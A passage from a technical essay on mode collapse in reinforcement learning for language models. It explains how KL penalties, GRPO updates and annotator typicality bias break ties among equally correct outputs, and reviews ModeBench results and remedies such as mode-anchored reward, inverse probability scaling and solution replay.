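GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, when rewards are equal, weakening the penalty does not make the model write the third program more often. In the second row, the bonus multiplies the third program's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. A bonus of β × ln 6, or about 0.09 when β is 0.05, would make the third program exactly as likely as the first.

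Without the penalty, even the ratios are undetermined. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a checker that gives correct outputs a 1 and all others a 0. Every mixture of correct outputs then earns an average reward of 1, so a model that always writes the first program and a model that writes each program a third of the time are both optimal.

Even a tiny penalty singles out one mixture. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. This limit gives correctness strict priority and breaks ties by closeness to the reference model instead of by human preference. The 6:3:1 ratio therefore determines how often the policy uses each style, even though it may only reflect how common each style was in the text the reference model learned from.

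### Does the objective call for a single output?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings, a model that loses its variety has correctly learned its training objective. One reason is that small differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability when the penalty for departing from the original model is weak. At a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

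That reason applies to near-ties. For exact ties, they rely on the reference model's ratios. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. If the reference model writes one correct program 98% of the time and two others 1% of the time each, the best policy does too, so it isn't diverse by this definition. The imbalance comes from the reference model, not the objective. If the reference model had written each program a third of the time, the best policy would have too.

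*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that the best policy gives every output a nonzero probability as long as the reference model does. This result is correct but guarantees very little, since even the second program's 0.01% probability in the last row of the table would satisfy it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further than GX-Chen and colleagues. They call collapse an inevitable result of maximizing expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy or training algorithm. Their argument rests on an equation for a simplified model that adjusts one number per output by following the gradient of expected reward:

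rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of output i, and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward.

Suppose outputs i and j are both correct and earn 1, and the policy produces wrong outputs, which earn 0, with probability e. The average reward is 1 − e, so both correct outputs have an advantage of e, and the right-hand side becomes e(pᵢ − pⱼ). The more common output therefore becomes more likely relative to the other, but only while the policy still produces wrong outputs. If every possible output were correct, the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ would never change.

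The equation therefore doesn't support the claim that collapse is inevitable for all ties. The paper's abstract also gives a different rule, in which the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule, the relative probabilities of tied outputs would not change. Some algorithms, including natural policy gradient, follow this rule in simple cases. Whether a tie survives depends on how the training algorithm increases reward, not just on expected reward.

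### How training widens a small lead

The shares can still drift a lot before the model stops making mistakes. Suppose the three programs again start in the ratio 6:3:1, and half the model's outputs are wrong. With all wrong outputs treated as one alternative, Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that when 99% of outputs are correct, the programs' shares of the correct outputs will be about 88%, 10% and 2%. If 90% of its outputs are correct at the start, the model has less to learn, and the first program's share rises only to about 76%.

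GRPO has a similar feedback loop. Suppose a group of eight answers contains three copies of program A, one copy of program B and four wrong programs. The four correct answers have the same advantage, but the update reinforces A three times and B only once, so A is likely to be even more common in the next group.

Rare solutions may get no reinforcement. A program that the model writes 1% of the time will be missing from about 85% of groups of 16 samples. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing and its expected effect on training approach zero, which makes collapse hard to reverse. They also conclude that the training process produces concentration, even though a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't itself favour it.

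An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this conclusion, despite their paper's title. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to give. Under the formula, 1 would stay more likely than 2 by the original ratio, so any run that settled on 2 had moved away from the objective's optimum.

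Sinha and colleagues report a similar result from a small grid, where an agent could reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by seven. Both outcomes earned the same reward. If the agent had taken every path equally often, it would have reached A about 83% of the time. After GRPO training, it reached A almost every time, although it had found both outcomes early on.

Dymetman gives a further explanation, which applies even if training works perfectly. A real language model cannot represent every distribution, so it may be unable to match the filtered reference model. Developers then have to use another policy, and a weak penalty favours whichever makes the fewest mistakes. In Dymetman's toy example, which has three correct outputs and two wrong ones, the filtered reference model would give the correct ones 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One available policy is right 93% of the time and nearly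 keeps those proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one of the correct outputs 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

This seems plausible for code. A model that always solves a task the same way has fewer ways to go wrong than one that switches between three designs, so reliability may require some loss of variety.

### How much variety disappears

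To measure the loss, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. The problems involve colouring a graph, combining numbers to reach a target, writing a Python function, solving an equation and planning a meal from a pantry. For each problem, a program checks the answer and identifies which solution it is. Answers that differ only in spacing, for instance, count as the same solution.

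The researchers measure diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If q is a solution's share of the correct answers, this is

1 − (sum of q² over all solutions)

which is 0.54 for shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and about 0.21 for 88%, 10% and 2%. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, this measure doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often.

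Training a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms in each of the five domains reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 cases. In the Python domain, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one version of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Seven leading commercial and open models also gave highly concentrated answers. On the first three difficulty levels, they answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average diversity of 0.232. A much smaller model, with under 2 billion parameters, had a diversity of 0.570, though it answered only 27.3% of its prompts. The tests didn't include earlier versions of the leading models, so they can't show which stage of training reduced the variety.

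Sampling more often recovers little of the lost variety. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to solve each of 128 graph problems eight times, all 1,024 answers were correct, but the average problem received only 1.16 different colourings. On the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average, 500 attempts found between one and four. In such cases, best-of-n sampling would have almost no alternatives to choose from, however good its reward model.

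### A tie-breaker hidden in human judgments

Training on human comparisons can also break ties, even when nobody asked annotators about style. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour responses that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A base model has only learned to predict text, so familiar wording gets a high probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the annotators' preference typicality bias.

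The KL formula shows why even a slight bias of this kind can matter. Suppose the reward for an output is its real quality plus α × log π_ref(y), where α measures the bias and the reference model stands in for the base model. Between outputs of equal quality, the best policy then has

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))^(1 + α/β)

Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and the ratio stays the same. If, for illustration, α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a ratio of 6:3:1 becomes 36:9:1, which gives the first program 78% of the total. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.05 raises the exponent to 3 and the first program's share to 89%, whereas it would leave a true tie unchanged.

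More comparisons would not solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a reward model that predicted annotators perfectly would reproduce their liking for familiar text. But equally correct outputs tie only on correctness, and familiar wording may be easier to understand. If so, part of the "bias" is a real preference that developers would want to keep. Separating that preference from the rest of the bias would require pairs that readers find equally clear as well as equally correct.

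Training also doesn't always cause collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* studied training on demonstrations. Some models started out more varied than the target data and others less, and this training could bring both kinds closer to it.

Verbalized sampling is a remedy for typicality bias that requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. Separate requests for one joke may all produce the most typical one, but a model writing a list can avoid repeating itself.

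Most of the effect of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers, using simple questions with many answers. The table shows how much of the answer set each prompt covered.

| Model | Answers allowed | Asking for all answers | Original verbalized sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
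| Llama 8B | 100 | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| Llama 8B | 1,000 | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 94.1% | 92.0% |

Moving the request for probabilities from the system's instructions to the user's prompt raised Llama's score slightly, to 93.8% with 100 answers, but GPT-4o still did better without the request. The comparison measures how many answers a model can list, not whether drawing from the stated probabilities gives a good spread. With code, a developer would also have to run the tests on every program in the list.

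### Training methods that keep several solutions

Developers who want the model itself to stay varied can change the reward, the training data or the penalty. These changes target different distributions and affect correctness differently.

| Method | Distribution among correct outputs | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | The reference model's ratios | Lower on average |
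| Mode-anchored reward | Equal for every output above a threshold | About the same or better |
| Inverse probability scaling | In proportion to reward | Main tests measured coverage instead |
| Replay of verified solutions | Closer to equal among solutions found so far | Higher on average |

D'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising β, the strength of the penalty, preserved more diversity but reduced the share of problems that a small model solved at least once in eight attempts. In theory, a stronger penalty should reduce accuracy only slightly. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(1/β), so a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would reach 99.96% at β = 0.1 and still keep its original ratios among correct outputs. The training runs may have stopped well short of that optimum, with the penalty slowing both the improvement and the drift from those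 ratios.

The penalty did better than replay in two domains, Python and pantry planning, where the original model already had enough variety. The penalty cannot help where the original model strongly favours one solution, because it only pulls the trained model back towards that preference.

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode-anchored reward augmentation, gives rarer good outputs a bonus that offsets their lower probability under the reference model. It uses the most likely good output as an anchor and gives any other good output, y, the anchor's reward plus β × log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)). With β = 0.05 and the 6:3:1 ratio, the second program gets a bonus of 0.035 and the third gets 0.09, so the best policy writes all three equally often.

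In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this bonus produced the two answers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness compared with ordinary training. The researchers also trained a chat model on creative questions. Its responses averaged 1.45 or 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the type of KL penalty, compared with 1.32 after GRPO. The number of distinct kinds of response rose from 3.96 to 4.14 or 4.62, but one measure of variety in meaning stayed below its level before training.

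This method gives every text the same probability, so a solution that can be written in more ways appears more often. If one design can be written in 1,000 slightly different ways and another in only ten, the first will be 100 times as common.

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, works on solutions instead. It divides each answer's reward by its solution's share of the group. In the group with three copies of A, one of B and four wrong programs, each copy of A gets 1/(3/8), or about 2.7, and B gets 1/(1/8), or 8. Each solution therefore receives a total of 8 before GRPO calculates the advantages, and A no longer benefits from being more frequent.

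The tests used problems with a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some data. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of valid answers that the trained model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. These figures don't measure how often the model's answers were valid, so they don't rule out a loss of correctness. The results depended heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, a group size of four gave 18%, barely better than GRPO, while larger groups gave 26% to 44%.

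The method aims to give each solution a probability proportional to its reward, so with graded rewards, a wrong output can still get a substantial probability. If the reward were the share of tests passed, a model choosing among the four programs from the first section would write D about 24% of the time, nearly as often as each program that passes every test. A reward of 1 or 0 avoids this because wrong outputs get a reward of 0, and therefore a target probability of 0.

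D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a remedy called replay, which saves one example of each correct solution the first time the model finds it. The model keeps training on fresh answers, but it also trains on up to 16 saved examples per problem, each weighted equally no matter how often the model has found that solution.

On the easiest level of ModeBench, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with replay solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than one trained with a standard version of GRPO. The variety in its answers was also equivalent to having about 1.9 times as many equally common solutions. Eight other training methods raised diversity in some domains but did worse on average on both measures.

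Much of the gain in correctness probably comes from the extra practice, not from the equal weights. When the model practised solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, overall correctness was about the same and only diversity was lower. The comparison runs used the same number of fresh answers and training updates, but not the same amount of computation.

The saved alternatives helped when the task changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model, then removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. But replay can preserve only what the model has found at least once, and it needs a checker that can tell whether two answers are the same solution, which nobody has for essays or large programs.

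### What an unbroken tie means for the three views

Strict priority assumes that several tied outputs remain when preferences are applied. If developers train for correctness first and consult reviewers afterwards, the model may produce only one solution for them to judge. Developers could collect preferences before the variety disappears, or preserve it with a method such as replay. If they set no second criterion, the reference model's ratios and the feedback loop still favor some tied outputs over others, much as software details decided ties in the standard kidney exchange.

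A combined reward has to overcome the same forces. If reviewers prefer the third program in the 6:3:1 example, a bonus of 0.05 at β = 0.05 multiplies that program's weight by only 2.7, so the first program remains more than twice as likely. A capped bonus can therefore give the preferred output the highest reward while the model still writes a different one most of the time.

For people who want tied outputs left equal, losing variety is harmless in a value tie. In a metric tie, however, the missing program may be the one a particular user would have chosen. Tie training does not bring it back, because it only preserves the reference model's ratio. Developers who want to offer that choice have to set a target for the spread and check during training that the model still meets it.
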